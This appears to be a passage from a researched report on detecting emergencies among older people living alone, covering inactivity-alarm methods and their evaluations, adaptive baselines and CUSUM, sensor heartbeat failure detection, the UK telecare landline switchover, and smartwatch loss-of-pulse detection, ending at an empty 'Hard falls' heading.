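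Planinc and Kampel, in *Detecting Unusual Inactivity by Introducing Activity Histogram Comparisons*, tested the older method on 103 days of recordings from an elderly couple's living room. After 45 days of training, it raised 35 alarms over the remaining 58 days, though the couple had called only six of those days unusual. Their own method raised fewer than 16. It counts activity in each hour and compares the whole day's pattern with the average one, so it can't raise an alarm for a fall at breakfast until the day is over. The test also puts the older method at a disadvantage, because a depth camera that covers part of one room records no activity whenever the couple are elsewhere in their home.

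### Clocks, rooms and rare long gaps

*Inactivity patterns and alarm generation in senior citizens´ houses* (Floeck and Litz, 2009) uses data from 20 flats in a German assisted-living project. It measures the *duration of inactivity*, which is the time since any sensor last registered activity. According to Wilhelm and Wahl, the deadline for each time of day comes from a smooth curve (a fourth-degree polynomial) instead of half-hour steps.

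Floeck and Litz let the user trade detection speed against false alarms by choosing the mean time between false alarms. A resident who accepts one false alarm a week gets faster detection than a resident who accepts only one a month. Most people find this easier to choose than the number of minutes of buffer they want.

Forty minutes without a signal is more worrying when someone is in the bathroom than when they are in an armchair. In 2011, Floeck's group proposed a method that tracks how long someone stays in a room. According to Wilhelm and Wahl, it accepts any stay of up to 20 minutes. For longer stays, it uses the last 21 days of data to estimate how likely a stay that long is, and raises an alarm if the probability is below 5 percent.

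In *Towards Detecting Inactivity Using an In-Home Monitoring System*, Moshtaghi, Zukerman and colleagues (2013) also look for unusually long silences within separate regions of a home. Most silences last minutes and a few last hours, so the longest one on record depends a lot on chance. They fit a statistical distribution to all the silences and use it to calculate how long a silence must be to count as rare. One candidate is the hyperexponential distribution, which combines several exponential curves and allows for more long silences than a single curve would. Every hour the software checks the current silence against the deadline for that region and time of day.

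Valera, Tan and Bai (2016), in *Improving the sensitivity of unobtrusive inactivity detection in sensor-enabled homes*, measured how much room-by-room deadlines can help. They used six months of data from 20 older people living alone in Singapore rental flats, each with four motion sensors and a switch on the front door. The deadline for a room is

T = μ − σ × ln(−ln(1 − p)).

Here μ and σ describe the typical size and spread of the longest stays in that room at around that time of day, and p is the chance that an ordinary longest stay will exceed the deadline. If μ is 25 minutes and σ is 10 minutes for the bathroom, the deadline is 71 minutes when p is 1 percent and 48 minutes when p is 10 percent. The software uses the deadline for the whole home if it is shorter than the one for the room.

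Valera and colleagues adjusted their own method, Cuddihy's and Moshtaghi's until each raised roughly one false alarm per home every three and a half weeks. Their room deadlines then detected a simulated emergency in the bathroom about three hours sooner than Cuddihy's method and 2.4 hours sooner than Moshtaghi's. In the kitchen, they detected one about two hours sooner than Cuddihy's and one and a half hours sooner than Moshtaghi's. They found no significant gain in the living room or bedroom, where people normally stay for hours. Moshtaghi's method used whole-home data because it had done worse with separate regions in earlier simulations.

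### A score for doubtful sensors

All of these methods rely on the sensors being right. If a cat walks past a motion sensor, the duration of inactivity drops to zero, even if the cat's owner has been on the floor since midnight. Wilhelm and Wahl therefore give each sensor a certainty c between 0 and 1, and replace the duration of inactivity with an *Inactivity Score* that a doubtful sensor only partly reduces:

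score now = (score a moment ago + time passed) × reduction factor.

When no sensor fires, the factor is 1 and the score grows by one every second. When a sensor fires, the factor is 1 − c. A fully trusted sensor (c = 1) resets the score to zero, as in Floeck and Litz's method, and a sensor with a certainty of 0.3 reduces the score to 70 percent of its value. If two sensors fire together, the software multiplies their factors, so the score falls further.

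A sensor has less impact when it fires again soon after its last trigger. If that trigger was within a window of 4 hours × (1 − c), where c is the sensor's certainty, the new impact is the normal impact times the fraction of the window that has passed. For a sensor with a certainty of 0.6, the window is 96 minutes, so a second trigger after five minutes has about a twentieth of the normal impact.

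Wilhelm and Wahl's printed equation does the opposite of what they describe. It multiplies 1 − c by the impact, so a small impact makes the score fall further. A factor of 1 − c × impact matches their wording. The table below applies that factor to the seven sensor events in their sample data. The score is in minutes and starts at an assumed 480, as if the home had been quiet for eight hours.

| Time | Sensor | Certainty | Score before | Factor | Score after |
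|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:32 | 4 | 0.8 | 480 | 0.20 | 96 |
| 06:48 | 1 | 0.6 | 112 | 0.40 | 45 |
| 06:53 | 1 | 0.6 | 50 | 0.97 | 48 |
| 07:13 | 1 | 0.6 | 68 | 0.88 | 60 |
| 07:20 | 2 | 0.9 | 67 | 0.10 | 7 |
| 08:13 | 3 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.70 | 42 |
| 09:56 | 1 | 0.6 | 145 | 0.40 | 58 |

Floeck and Litz's clock would reset to zero at all seven events. With the equation as printed, the 06:53 trigger would cut the score from 50 minutes to one, although the same doubtful sensor had fired five minutes earlier. If the error is only in the printed equation and not in the code, it doesn't affect the test results.

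The deadline is a limit on the score, and the software works it out afresh for every moment of the day:

1. It takes the same time of day on each of the past 70 days, using only weekdays on a weekday and only weekends on a weekend.
2. For each of those days, it finds the highest score within an hour either side.
3. It takes the largest of these scores, but caps it at an outlier bound: the upper quartile plus one and a half times the distance between the lower and upper quartiles.
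4. It doubles the result.

Suppose the quartiles at 9:30 on past weekdays were 40 and 60 minutes, and the score reached 300 one morning because the resident was out. The bound is 60 + 1.5 × 20 = 90 minutes, so the limit is 180 minutes. Without the bound, that morning would have raised the limit to ten hours for as long as it stayed in the 70-day window.

The doubling and the two-hour window explain much of the method's delay. Suppose a man is always up by 7:30 and his sensors are fully reliable. If he collapses at 11 p.m., the limit stays at about twice his normal night's silence until the window has moved past his usual rising time. The alarm comes soon after 8:30 a.m., about nine and a half hours after the collapse. If he collapses at 9:30 a.m., when the limit is 180 minutes, the alarm comes at around 12:30 p.m.

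### Five methods on the same recordings

Wilhelm and Wahl rebuilt the four older methods with the settings that their inventors recommended and ran all five on the same seven datasets, three from motion sensors and four from household water meters. The recordings contained no real emergencies, so every alarm counted as false. To simulate an emergency, the researchers cut off the activity signals at a random moment and timed the wait for an alarm, up to seven days. They did this 1,000 times for each dataset and noise level. For the noisy versions, they lowered the sensors' certainties and added false triggers, which continued after the emergency began.

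| Method | Mean time to alarm, no noise | Mean time to alarm, high noise | False alarms | Emergencies not detected in seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuddihy and colleagues | 7 h 45 min | 2 days 20 h | More than Wilhelm and Wahl's overall, but fewer in one home | Many |
| Floeck and Litz | 6 h 59 min | 13 h 18 min | More than Wilhelm and Wahl's | Fewer |
| Room stays (Floeck's group) | 3 h 5 min | 4 days 17 h | Among the two highest | Many |
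| Moshtaghi and colleagues | 2 h 56 min | 3 h 10 min | Among the two highest | Many, at every noise level |
| Wilhelm and Wahl | 5 h 23 min | 7 h 16 min | Fewest: 0.09 a day without noise | Few |

Moshtaghi's method had the shortest average detection time, about three hours with or without noise, but the averages exclude emergencies that a method failed to detect within seven days, and Moshtaghi's missed many. Wilhelm and Wahl's method was slower on the emergencies it detected but seldom missed one, and it raised the fewest false alarms. It is unclear which method raised the most, because one passage of the paper ranks the room-stay method first and Moshtaghi's second, while a later one gives Moshtaghi's the highest number.

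The paper's conclusion also uses inconsistent units, giving 0.09 false alarms a day without noise but 0.06 "per week" with high noise. Since 0.09 a day is 0.63 a week, that would be a tenfold drop, but the results section reports only that false alarms tended to decrease. The second figure is probably per day too, which makes one false alarm about every 17 days. The conclusion calls the high-noise detection time of 7 hours 16 minutes a median, while the results table lists it as a mean. Noise reduces false alarms because noisy sensors raise the limits, which also makes detection slower.

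A method's place in this ranking depends heavily on its settings. For the Singapore comparison, Valera and colleagues tuned Cuddihy's and Moshtaghi's methods to raise only about 0.3 false alarms a week. Wilhelm and Wahl tested each older method at a single setting, and a more cautious setting would have given Moshtaghi's method fewer false alarms but a longer delay. A fairer test would plot each method's delay across a range of false-alarm rates, or use the same rate for all of them, as Valera and colleagues did.

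Hefei's fixed rule can serve as a rough yardstick for Wilhelm and Wahl's learned deadline. The fixed rule generates at most 0.02 alerts per person a day in Luyang, compared with 0.09 for the learned deadline, but takes about 12 hours on the assumptions above, compared with five and a half. Because the residents and sensors differ, these figures can't show whether either approach is better at the same false-alarm rate.

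Almost half the test days may also provide little evidence about the people the method is for. One of the seven homes had two residents, and it supplied 788 of the roughly 2,000 days, or 48 percent of the days left after excluding the ten weeks each method needed to settle. In a shared home, one person's movements hide the other's inactivity, and a second person could call for help anyway.

The simulated emergencies are simpler than real ones. Someone who has fallen may crawl, wave or knock over a chair in view of a motion sensor, and each movement would lower the score and postpone the alarm. A leaking tap could have the same effect in a system that relies on a water meter. The simulated emergencies also start at random moments, often when the silence has already lasted hours, so the alarm comes sooner. Many real falls happen while people are moving about, so the silence starts from zero.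 Real delays could therefore be longer than the test suggests, although deadlines are also shorter during active hours.

The method also cannot detect whether anyone is home, and the Putuo figures suggest that empty homes could be a main source of false alarms in practice. Cuddihy's method at least uses the front door to do so.

Wilhelm and Wahl present their method as a fallback for when an emergency button or wearable device fails because of a flat battery or misuse. They do not recommend it as a main alarm because they consider a mean of more than seven hours too long for a person in acute need.

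### Trials in people's homes

Fritz, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026), in *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place*, put sensors in the homes of 48 people on low incomes in the US Pacific Northwest, and 46 of them had the sensors for six months. Software compared each person's recent behaviour with their own baseline and raised six kinds of alert, about things such as time at home, kitchen use, bathing and sleep. Some thresholds were fixed, including 48 hours without door use, which matches Hefei's higher level.

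The system raised 4,719 alerts, a little more than one every two days in each home. That is six times the rate in Wilhelm and Wahl's test, even though the software suppressed repeats of the same kind within a week. With six kinds of alert over 26 weeks, a home could get at most about 156 alerts, and the average home got 98. On average, then, each kind of alert went off in most weeks, so it gave little information about any particular week.

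Community health workers and nurses followed up 3,698 of the alerts, which led to 1,060 contacts with participants and 72 interventions. About one alert in 66 and one contact in 15 led to an intervention. These are not rates of real emergencies, because the researchers told participants that the system was not for emergencies. Staff also received alerts only in business hours, so an alert raised on a Friday night arrived at nine on Monday. In this trial, a sensitive baseline created a lot of work, some of which led to care. Because there was no comparison group, we can't tell how many of the 72 problems would have been found anyway.

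In a trial with older people in rural areas, reported in *IoT-Based Intervention and Home Support to Address Frailty-Related Vulnerability and Well-Being* (2026), researchers set the first inactivity thresholds from each person's observed routine, and caregivers then adjusted them. Caregivers can allow for things that sensors do not record, such as a planned holiday or a recent illness.

A pilot in Kuala Lumpur will use radar and thermal sensors to detect falls and unusual inactivity in up to 50 homes. AsiaOne's *Living alone, but not alone* (2026) reports that it should start early in 2027 and run for six months, which amounts to at most 25 person-years. San Francisco's rate for people aged 85 and over is 27 emergencies per 1,000 people a year. At that rate, the organisers should expect fewer than one person to be found helpless or dead during the pilot. The pilot can therefore measure false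 alarms and running costs, but it will provide almost no evidence of how many emergencies the sensors detect. Testing that directly would take thousands of homes, so researchers simulate emergencies by switching off the data.

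## When the routine changes or the equipment fails

A learned deadline works only while the person keeps roughly the routine that the software recorded as her baseline and the sensors keep reporting. *Baseline drift* is a change in the person's ordinary pattern that makes the old baseline wrong. Software can adapt to such a change, but it may then also come to treat an illness as normal. Equipment failure is a separate problem, because the software receives no signal whether a sensor is dead or the person is motionless.

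### Holidays, seasons and slow decline

Ghayvat, Awais and colleagues (2019), in *Smart Aging System*, sort changes in behaviour by how long they last. Short-term changes, such as extra trips to the toilet during a stomach upset, last from a few days to a month. Long-term changes take months or years, such as a growing use of the microwave and shower, which may point to memory loss. They consider these the hardest to detect and say even carers struggle to notice them. They class changes on weekends and public holidays as seasonal.

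For an alarm, it also matters whether the change is harmless. A two-week holiday empties the home temporarily, while a new job changes the routine permanently. A guest's movement can hide the resident's stillness. Cold weather keeps people indoors every year. Slow decline is harder to recognize because it has no clear start and each week looks much like the one before.

*Motion Sensor-Based Detection of Outlier Days Supporting Continuous Health Assessment* (Mertens, Debard and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector for sudden changes in a person's routine. It divides the day into short intervals and records which room the person is in during each one. It then builds a reference day from the most common room in each interval over the preceding days. At the end of the day, it counts the intervals that differ from the reference day, and flags the day if the count is well above the recent average,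 normally by three standard deviations.

The researchers tested the detector in the homes of three people, with cameras in most rooms so that they could check the results. It flagged ten days. On one of them, a woman lost her balance and fell in the bathroom, crawled towards her bedroom and lay on the floor for several hours until a nurse found her that night. On two others, a man fell asleep at his living-room table and never went to bed. The only day flagged in the third home was one when the resident was out for a long afternoon. Two of the ten days had no visible explanation. Because the reference day changes with the person's routine, the detector adapts to the seasons automatically, but Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that it does not detect gradual changes.

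### How an adapting baseline hides a decline

Suppose sensors in a woman's flat record 300 minutes of movement on a typical day, and software raises an alarm when a day's total falls more than 60 minutes below her baseline. One version of the software uses a *sliding window*, which sets the baseline to the average of the past 30 days. The other version always uses the original 300 minutes. The example ignores ordinary day-to-day variation to keep the arithmetic simple.

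| Change in her routine | Sliding 30-day baseline | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Slow decline: half a minute less movement each day | No alarm | First alarm on day 121, then every day |
| She starts going to a day centre: 80 minutes less movement at home, all at once | Eight daily alarms, then none | An alarm every day |

After a year of decline, her movement has dropped from five hours a day to less than two. The sliding baseline has fallen too, so each day is only about eight minutes below it and the alarm never goes off. The fixed baseline detects the decline after four months, but it would also raise an alarm about the day centre every day until somebody changed the setting or stopped reading the alarms.

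A longer window doesn't solve the problem, because any window long enough to include her behaviour from before the decline also includes her old timetable. With a 240-day average, the decline would set off its first alarm after more than seven months, and the day centre would set off 60 false alarms.

### Adding up small shortfalls

Both versions judge each day separately, so they miss a small shortfall that persists. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds the shortfalls up. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for monitoring industrial production, and it is a standard method of *change-point detection*, which looks for the moment when a stream of data starts to behave differently. To detect a fall in activity, the software calculates

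S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + m − x(t) − k)

and raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds a threshold h. Here x(t) is the average daily movement in week t, and m is the reference value, 300 minutes. The allowance k is a shortfall small enough to ignore. Taking the maximum with zero stops a run of good weeks from building up a credit that would hide a later decline.

With k = 5 and h = 30, the slow decline produces these totals:

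| Week | Average minutes a day, x | Shortfall, m − x | After the allowance | Running total, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 298 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 294.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 291 | 9 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 287.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 5 | 284 | 16 | 11 | 23 |
| 6 | 280.5 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 |

The alarm goes off in week 6, when her daily movement has fallen by about 20 minutes. A single week with a cold, at 20 minutes below normal, would add 15 to the total, and three ordinary weeks would bring it back to zero.

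If her ordinary days vary independently with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, these settings give roughly one false alarm in 20 years. Halving the threshold to 15 would catch the decline only one week sooner and would raise a false alarm about every 16 months. Real days are not independent, since a cold or a heatwave affects a whole week, so false alarms would be more frequent than these estimates.

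CUSUM detects a change but doesn't show whether it is harmless. The day centre would push the total to 75 in the first week. Somebody then has to ask her about it and, if the answer is reassuring, set m to 220 and S back to zero. Unlike a sliding window, this baseline moves only after a person has approved the move. If she is 15 minutes a day less active in the cold months, the total passes 30 and raises an alarm in the fourth week of every winter. Comparing each week with the same week a year earlier removes that alarm, but only once the system has a year of records.

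CUSUM is too slow to detect a fall, so a home needs two detectors. One works in hours, using the deadlines from the previous section, and its alarms warrant a phone call the same day. The other works in weeks, and its alarms warrant a conversation or a medical check-up. The slow detector also guards against drift in the fast one's learned deadlines. If a woman gets up a minute later each day, the 70-day reference window behind Wilhelm and Wahl's Inactivity Score adapts to her new routine, and after four months the alarm for a collapse at bedtime comes up to two hours later.

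### A late visitor and a long nap

Some false alarms occur when the sensors work and the routine has hardly changed, because the software lacks a fact that any relative would know. *An Approach for Representing Sensor Data to Validate Alerts* (Muñoz, Serrano and colleagues, 2012) describes two such alarms from Necesity, a monitoring system that its developers piloted in about 100 homes in Murcia, Spain. Necesity uses a motion sensor in each room that the resident uses, pressure sensors in the bed and the favourite sofa or armchair, and a switch on the front door.

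In the first home, the resident was asleep when a relative who sometimes stayed overnight came in at 02:08. He set off the hall sensor and went to his own room, which had no sensors. The bed sensor still showed somebody in bed, but Necesity gave priority to motion sensors because pressure sensors sometimes stay on after a person gets up, so it placed the resident in the hall. Movement in the hall stopped at 02:20. Necesity treated thirty minutes without movement in a hall at night as a sign of a fall, so it sent an alert at 02:50. This often happened at night in the monitored homes.

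The second alert came at 18:14, when a resident had been resting on the sofa for longer than the 108 minutes the system allowed in the afternoon. According to the log, she had slept only five hours the night before.

Extra rules let the software explain both cases. If the hall is still for the minute before the front door opens and active in the minute after, the software concludes that someone has come in. If the order is reversed, it concludes that someone has gone out. If there is movement both before and after, it draws no conclusion. When the resident has company at night, and her profile lists overnight visitors as possible, the bed sensor takes priority over the hall sensor. A nap may run up to an hour over the usual limit if she slept less than seven hours the night before. A carer receives a short written explanation with the alert, can replay the previous 24 hours as graphs or a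 3D animation, and then decides whether to act.

The paper demonstrates these rules on the same cases that inspired them, so it doesn't show how many false alarms they would remove elsewhere, or whether they would suppress a real alarm. Both rules carry some risk. A bad night followed by a long nap can be the start of an illness, and a woman who fainted on the sofa would wait up to an hour longer for help. If the bed sensor stuck after she got up, she could be lying in the hall while the software recorded her as in bed, though a relative in the next room might hear her.

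*Declared absences* are a simpler remedy for holidays. Mertens and colleagues' design lets a user exclude days on which the person has planned a trip. This works only if somebody remembers to enter the trip, and residents in the early General Electric system often failed to remember their button. A declared absence also needs an end date, or monitoring could stay off after the person comes home. If the front door has not opened by the evening of the planned return, that is a missing signal, and a fairly strong one, because the person said when she would be back.

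### Weeks without going out

Becoming housebound is a gradual problem that can be defined in software in advance. Tanaka, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Detection System for Six Kinds of Abnormal Behavior of the Elderly*, tested detectors for this and five other problems at Hokkaido University in Japan. Because real episodes are rare and long studies are expensive, they simulated one resident in a studio flat with 41 sensors, then trained the software on nine years of data and tested it on another nine.

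In the simulation, housebound episodes lasted 14 days on average, and outings fell to about one every two weeks. Semi-bedridden episodes averaged 30 days, during which the resident took an extra 40-minute nap, rested half an hour longer and went out about once a week. The software identifies a housebound episode when outings stay below a learned limit for more than seven days. The resident normally went out about four times a day and the limit was 0.14 outings a day, so the rule detects more than a week without any outing. The software identifies a semi-bedridden episode when sleep exceeds 8.13 hours on more than seven days in a row. The rule needs a long run of days because average sleep was 8.02 hours, so a single day above the limit means almost nothing.

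The software detected all eight semi-bedridden episodes with no false alarms, and all 17 housebound episodes with 0.004 false alarms a day, or about 13 in nine years. Housebound episodes were also rare, so even at that low rate only 54 percent of the housebound alarms were real. An episode counted as detected if the alarm overlapped with any part of it. In live use, the housebound alarm could not sound before the eighth day, more than halfway through an average episode.

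Eight episodes is also a small sample. A method that catches only 70 percent of such episodes would still catch all eight about 6 percent of the time.

A larger doubt is that the same simulator generated the training and test data, so the software was tested on the researchers' own assumptions about how a housebound person behaves. In the simulator, outings drop abruptly from about four a day to almost none, whereas a real person might give up the evening walk in March and the shops in June. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator leaves out several things, including sensor failures, a resident who sleeps on the floor, and a summer habit of sleeping on the sofa. They believe that real results would be similar, except perhaps for falls, but have not compared their simulated episodes with real ones. The test therefore supports the week-long rule for abrupt changes but provides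 little evidence about slow ones.

### When a sensor stops reporting

In the Murcia homes, only about 10 percent of alerts concerned the resident, and the rest came from low batteries and malfunctioning sensors. A sensor error also accounted for one of the ten days that Mertens and colleagues' detector flagged.

Motion sensors are prone to this confusion because they transmit only when something moves. Mertens and colleagues therefore programmed each sensor to send a heartbeat signal if it had detected no motion for ten minutes. The monitoring computer should then receive a signal from a working sensor at least every ten minutes, whether or not anyone is home. A longer gap suggests a problem with the sensor, its battery or the radio link.

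A computer cannot prove from silence alone that a sensor has failed if messages on the network can take any length of time to arrive. Suppose it declares a sensor dead after 15 minutes of silence. The sensor may have crashed, or its heartbeat may arrive after 16 minutes. At the 15-minute mark, the computer has received the same messages in both cases, so it must reach the same verdict, which will be wrong in one of them. A longer deadline has the same problem, because a heartbeat could still arrive after it.

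Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one machine may crash, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group of machines will reach agreement. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) examines how good a failure detector must be to get round this. It judges detectors on *completeness*, meaning that every crashed machine eventually comes under permanent suspicion, and *accuracy*, which limits wrong suspicions. A complete detector can wrongly suspect working machines many times and still make agreement possible, provided that most machines keep working and that it eventually stops suspecting at least one of them.

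Their detectors are useful because a wrong suspicion does little harm and the detector can withdraw it. A monitoring service can treat sensor faults the same way. "The bathroom sensor has not reported since 10:40" is easy to send and easy to cancel when the next heartbeat arrives.

The suspicion level in Hayashibara and colleagues' detector gives a way to decide when to send it. The formula is

φ = −log₁₀(chance that a heartbeat would arrive later than this).

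A φ of 1 means that one heartbeat in ten is this late, and a φ of 3 means one in a thousand. If heartbeats arrive every ten minutes with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, φ reaches 3 about a minute and a half after the heartbeat was due. But home radio links also lose messages. If one in a hundred is lost, φ will reach 3 for at least one heartbeat in a hundred, so it would be wiser to wait until several are missing. Even several in a row can be lost to a single cause, such as a running microwave oven.

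A heartbeat shows only that the battery, the processor and the radio work. A sensor blocked by a new wardrobe still sends heartbeats, and so can a charged pendant left on a bedside table. A pet can set off the sensors while the person is still, and Mertens and colleagues limit their system to people who live alone without free-running pets. Blocked sensors tend to cause false alarms, but a pet or an unworn pendant is more dangerous because it can hide an emergency.

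Comparing sensors can expose some of these faults. If the bathroom sensor sends heartbeats but reports no movement for a whole day, while the bedroom and kitchen sensors report as much movement as usual, something is probably blocking its view.

### Reporting "I cannot see"

A system with heartbeats can separate an inactive home from one that it cannot observe, and its messages should keep the two apart:

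| Heartbeats | Movement | Message |
|---|---|---|
| All arriving | Recent | "Movement in the kitchen at 10:40." |
| All arriving | None past the deadline | "No movement since 07:10. All sensors are working." |
| One sensor missing | Recent elsewhere | "Bathroom sensor not reporting since 09:05. Other rooms normal." |
| All missing | Unknown | "Cannot see the home since 09:05. Last movement 08:50, bedroom." |

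The second message is a missing-signal alarm about the person, and the last two are about equipment. If a screen shows "no activity" for both, the responder has to guess which it is. Given the proportions in Murcia, most guesses of "it's probably the battery" would be right, so people would learn to ignore alerts about the person. Low-battery warnings should go to whoever changes the batteries, well before the sensor stops.

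A total loss of contact still needs a response. The earlier example assumed one emergency every five years and a phone call once the probability of harm reaches 0.1 percent. A broken sensor is not evidence that she is hurt, but each day without monitoring adds about 0.055 percent to the chance that an emergency has happened unseen. After two days that chance is 0.11 percent, so somebody should ring her. If nobody can phone her and nobody else sees her, it reaches the 1 percent threshold for a visit after about 18 days. A power cut needs a faster response because it leaves her in the dark as well as disabling the sensors.

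The software must also keep blind periods out of the baseline, just as it leaves out trips away from home.

### Britain's telecare and the end of the old phone network

Many British telecare alarms reach the monitoring centre over a landline, and phone companies are replacing analogue landlines with internet-based ones. Older alarms do not always work on the new lines. A pendant alarm is normally silent, so unless the unit makes regular test calls, the monitoring centre cannot tell a customer whose line has failed from one who is well.

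Leaving people on the old network is risky too. The UK government's *Moving landlines to digital technologies* reports that the network had more than 2,600 major incidents in 2024/25 and that repairs now depend on parts recycled from sections no longer in use.

According to the telecoms regulator Ofcom (2025), the broadband and phone company Virgin Media disconnected telecare customers who did not engage with the move to digital landlines, although it knew the risks. Their alarms could not reach a monitoring centre while they were disconnected, which put thousands of people at "direct risk of harm". Between August 2022 and December 2023, the company also failed to properly identify and record which customers had telecare, so they missed out on tailored support. Virgin Media should have treated silence from a customer with a personal alarm as a reason to check on that customer.

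Ofcom fined Virgin Media £23.8 million in December 2025, after a 30 percent discount for admitting liability and settling. Ofcom began investigating when the company reported serious incidents in November and December 2023, but its announcement of the fine does not include the number of people injured or killed. Such harm is hard to count because a call for help that never connects leaves no record at the monitoring centre.

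Writing for BT, the largest phone company involved, Baker says in *Digital Voice* that after the incidents the industry paused moving customers to digital phone lines without their agreement if their telecare might stop working. Virgin Media contacted 42,991 telecare customers to help them through the change, and now keeps trying to reach those who do not respond instead of disconnecting them.

In February 2026 Ofcom raised concerns that BT staff could be wrong about whether a customer used telecare, and that restoring a failed line could take too long. BT agreed to add system alerts, better training and stronger checks after each move. Ofcom closed the case in September, with the last changes due by the end of November (Jackson, *Ofcom secure BT changes to protect vulnerable UK users*, 2026).

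BT has also tried a safer way to get an answer from a small group of customers who had ignored letters, e-mails, calls and texts over two years. It temporarily paused their broadband but left their landlines running, according to Telecompaper's *BT says over 95% of customers have migrated to digital landlines*. Customers notice the loss and have a reason to get in touch, and an alarm on the landline still works. The method can't be used with customers who have a landline but no broadband.

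By 30 November 2026 the industry had moved more than 96 percent of 35.2 million landlines off analogue service, which leaves up to 1.4 million. The figure comes from a letter by the telecoms minister, Ian Murray, that Jackson reprinted in *Telecoms Minister urges UK providers to complete analogue phone switch-off safely* (2026). Openreach, which runs most of the network, is due to finish by 31 January 2027, and Virgin Media O2 and KCOM, in Hull, later that year. Murray warned that the remaining customers may include some of the most vulnerable. That is plausible, since someone who is ill or confused is less likely to answer a letter about phone lines.

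In some places, telecare alarms are being upgraded more slowly than the phone lines they use. In a survey of councils, the Local Government Association's *Digital switchover* found that 16 of 63 telecare providers had gone fully digital, while 13 had upgraded fewer than half of their alarms or none.

New equipment can also lose its connection. A digital landline needs electricity in the home, and Ofcom requires phone companies to provide only one hour of access to emergency services in a power cut. Companies that signed the UK government's charter promised to work towards longer back-up. Some replacement alarms rely on 2G or 3G mobile networks that are also being switched off, according to the *Digital Communities PSTN Report*. A monitoring centre that expects a daily heartbeat from every alarm would discover any of these failures within a day, provided it knows which customers to ring when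 the heartbeat stops.

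## Asking the person first: fall and loss-of-pulse detection

When a monitoring centre loses contact with a home, its staff can phone the customer. A watch can check on its wearer directly, by vibrating and showing a button marked "I'm OK". This prompt creates a second expected signal, the wearer's reply, with a deadline of seconds instead of hours. Google sells a watch that reacts when it can no longer detect a pulse, and Apple sells one that reacts when its wearer falls hard and then lies still.

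### From a lost pulse to an emergency call

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the person quickly loses consciousness and cannot call for help. Shah and Sunshine (2025), in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, report that the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10 percent for every minute without resuscitation. In Seattle and the surrounding county, 20 percent of people survive if somebody witnesses the arrest, and 4 percent if nobody does. They calculate that if a watch were as effective as a witness, it would save one life for every six unwitnessed arrests. That is probably optimistic, because a watch can only call an ambulance, while a bystander can start chest compressions at once.

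The watch shines green light into the skin and measures how much comes back. Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the wrist, so the signal pulses. An emergency call goes out only after six steps:

1. The pulsing part of the signal drops suddenly and steeply while the motion sensor registers stillness.
2. A neural network estimates from both sensors how likely it is that the pulse has just stopped.
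3. The watch switches on extra lights and light sensors to look for a weak pulse.
4. It vibrates and shows a check-in for 15 seconds. A tap, a movement of the wrist or a detected pulse ends the process.
5. It plays a loud sound and counts down for 20 seconds. Now only a tap cancels the call.
6. It calls emergency services, and a recorded message gives the location and reports that the wearer has no pulse and has not responded.

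Based on the timings in Google's instructions for use, *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025), the wearer has 35 seconds to reply, and the background checks before the first prompt take up to 20 seconds.

### Testing without waiting for arrests

Google tested the watch on patients with implanted defibrillators, devices that shock the heart back into rhythm. Doctors test such an implant by briefly stopping the heart from pumping, and the patients wore a watch during this test. Google could not wait for wearers' hearts to stop on their own. Shah and Sunshine estimate that recording a few hundred arrests that way would take millions of person-years of monitoring.

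During a loss of pulse, the signal at the wrist looked much the same as when a tourniquet cuts off the blood supply to a healthy person's arm. Tourniquets are safer and easier to use, so the researchers collected most of their data with them. They developed the algorithm on simulated arrests in 99 people and more than 100,000 hours of data from other people's daily lives.

In *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that the finished system had a sensitivity of 67.23 percent in the tourniquet test (95 percent confidence interval 64.32 to 70.05), which means it missed about one simulated arrest in three. The interval is narrow because there were many simulations, but it does not account for the possibility that a tourniquet is a poor imitation of an arrest.

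Real arrests can come on slowly. Van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues (2026), in *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch*, put a Samsung watch on a dying 82-year-old man in intensive care. His pulse weakened over about three minutes. Their own algorithm correctly identified the arrest when they ran it on the recording afterwards. Google's first step requires a sudden drop, so a decline like his might not pass it.

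Google warns that a cardiac arrest can happen without an alert. The watch collects data for loss-of-pulse detection only when the wearer is still, and Google does not intend the feature for people with coronary artery disease or others at high risk of sudden cardiac death.

### One false call in 21.67 user-years

Shah and colleagues also had people wear the watch in everyday life. Across two studies, it made one unintentional emergency call in 21.67 user-years. At that rate, a million watches in use would make about 46,000 such calls a year, or 126 a day.

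A rate based on a single event is very uncertain. If false calls occur independently, the 95 percent interval runs from one call per 850 user-years to one per 4, or about 1,200 to 257,000 calls a year for a million wearers. Google's instructions give a rate of one false call in 7.75 user-years, which is probably the same call divided by the wear time from only one of the studies.

Most of these calls would be false even at the low end. Hundreds of arrests in millions of person-years, taken literally, is about 100 a year among a million wearers. The watch would detect about 67 of them, so emergency services would receive roughly one real call for every 690 false ones. If detection saved one in six of those 67 people, the feature would save about 11 lives a year, with more than 4,000 false calls for each life saved. That may well be worth it if a sleepy wearer answers the call handler and the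 call ends within a minute. The trade-off is worse if nobody answers and an ambulance sets out. US regulators cleared the feature in February 2025, as Shi (2025) announced for Google, which now offers it in 16 countries.

Without the prompts there would be far more false calls. In one study the prompt appeared 16 times, and wearers dismissed it 15 times. Someone whose heart has stopped can't dismiss it, so an unanswered prompt multiplies the odds of an arrest by about 16, compared with 3 for the unanswered phone call in the earlier example. Because the study had only 16 prompts, the true share that wearers dismiss could be anywhere from 70 to almost 100 percent.

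Tourniquets are useful for testing because cutting off blood to the wrist can look like cardiac arrest to the sensors. A wearer who falls asleep on her arm can also cut off the blood to her wrist and cause a false alarm, and she is then asleep when the prompt arrives.

### Hard falls

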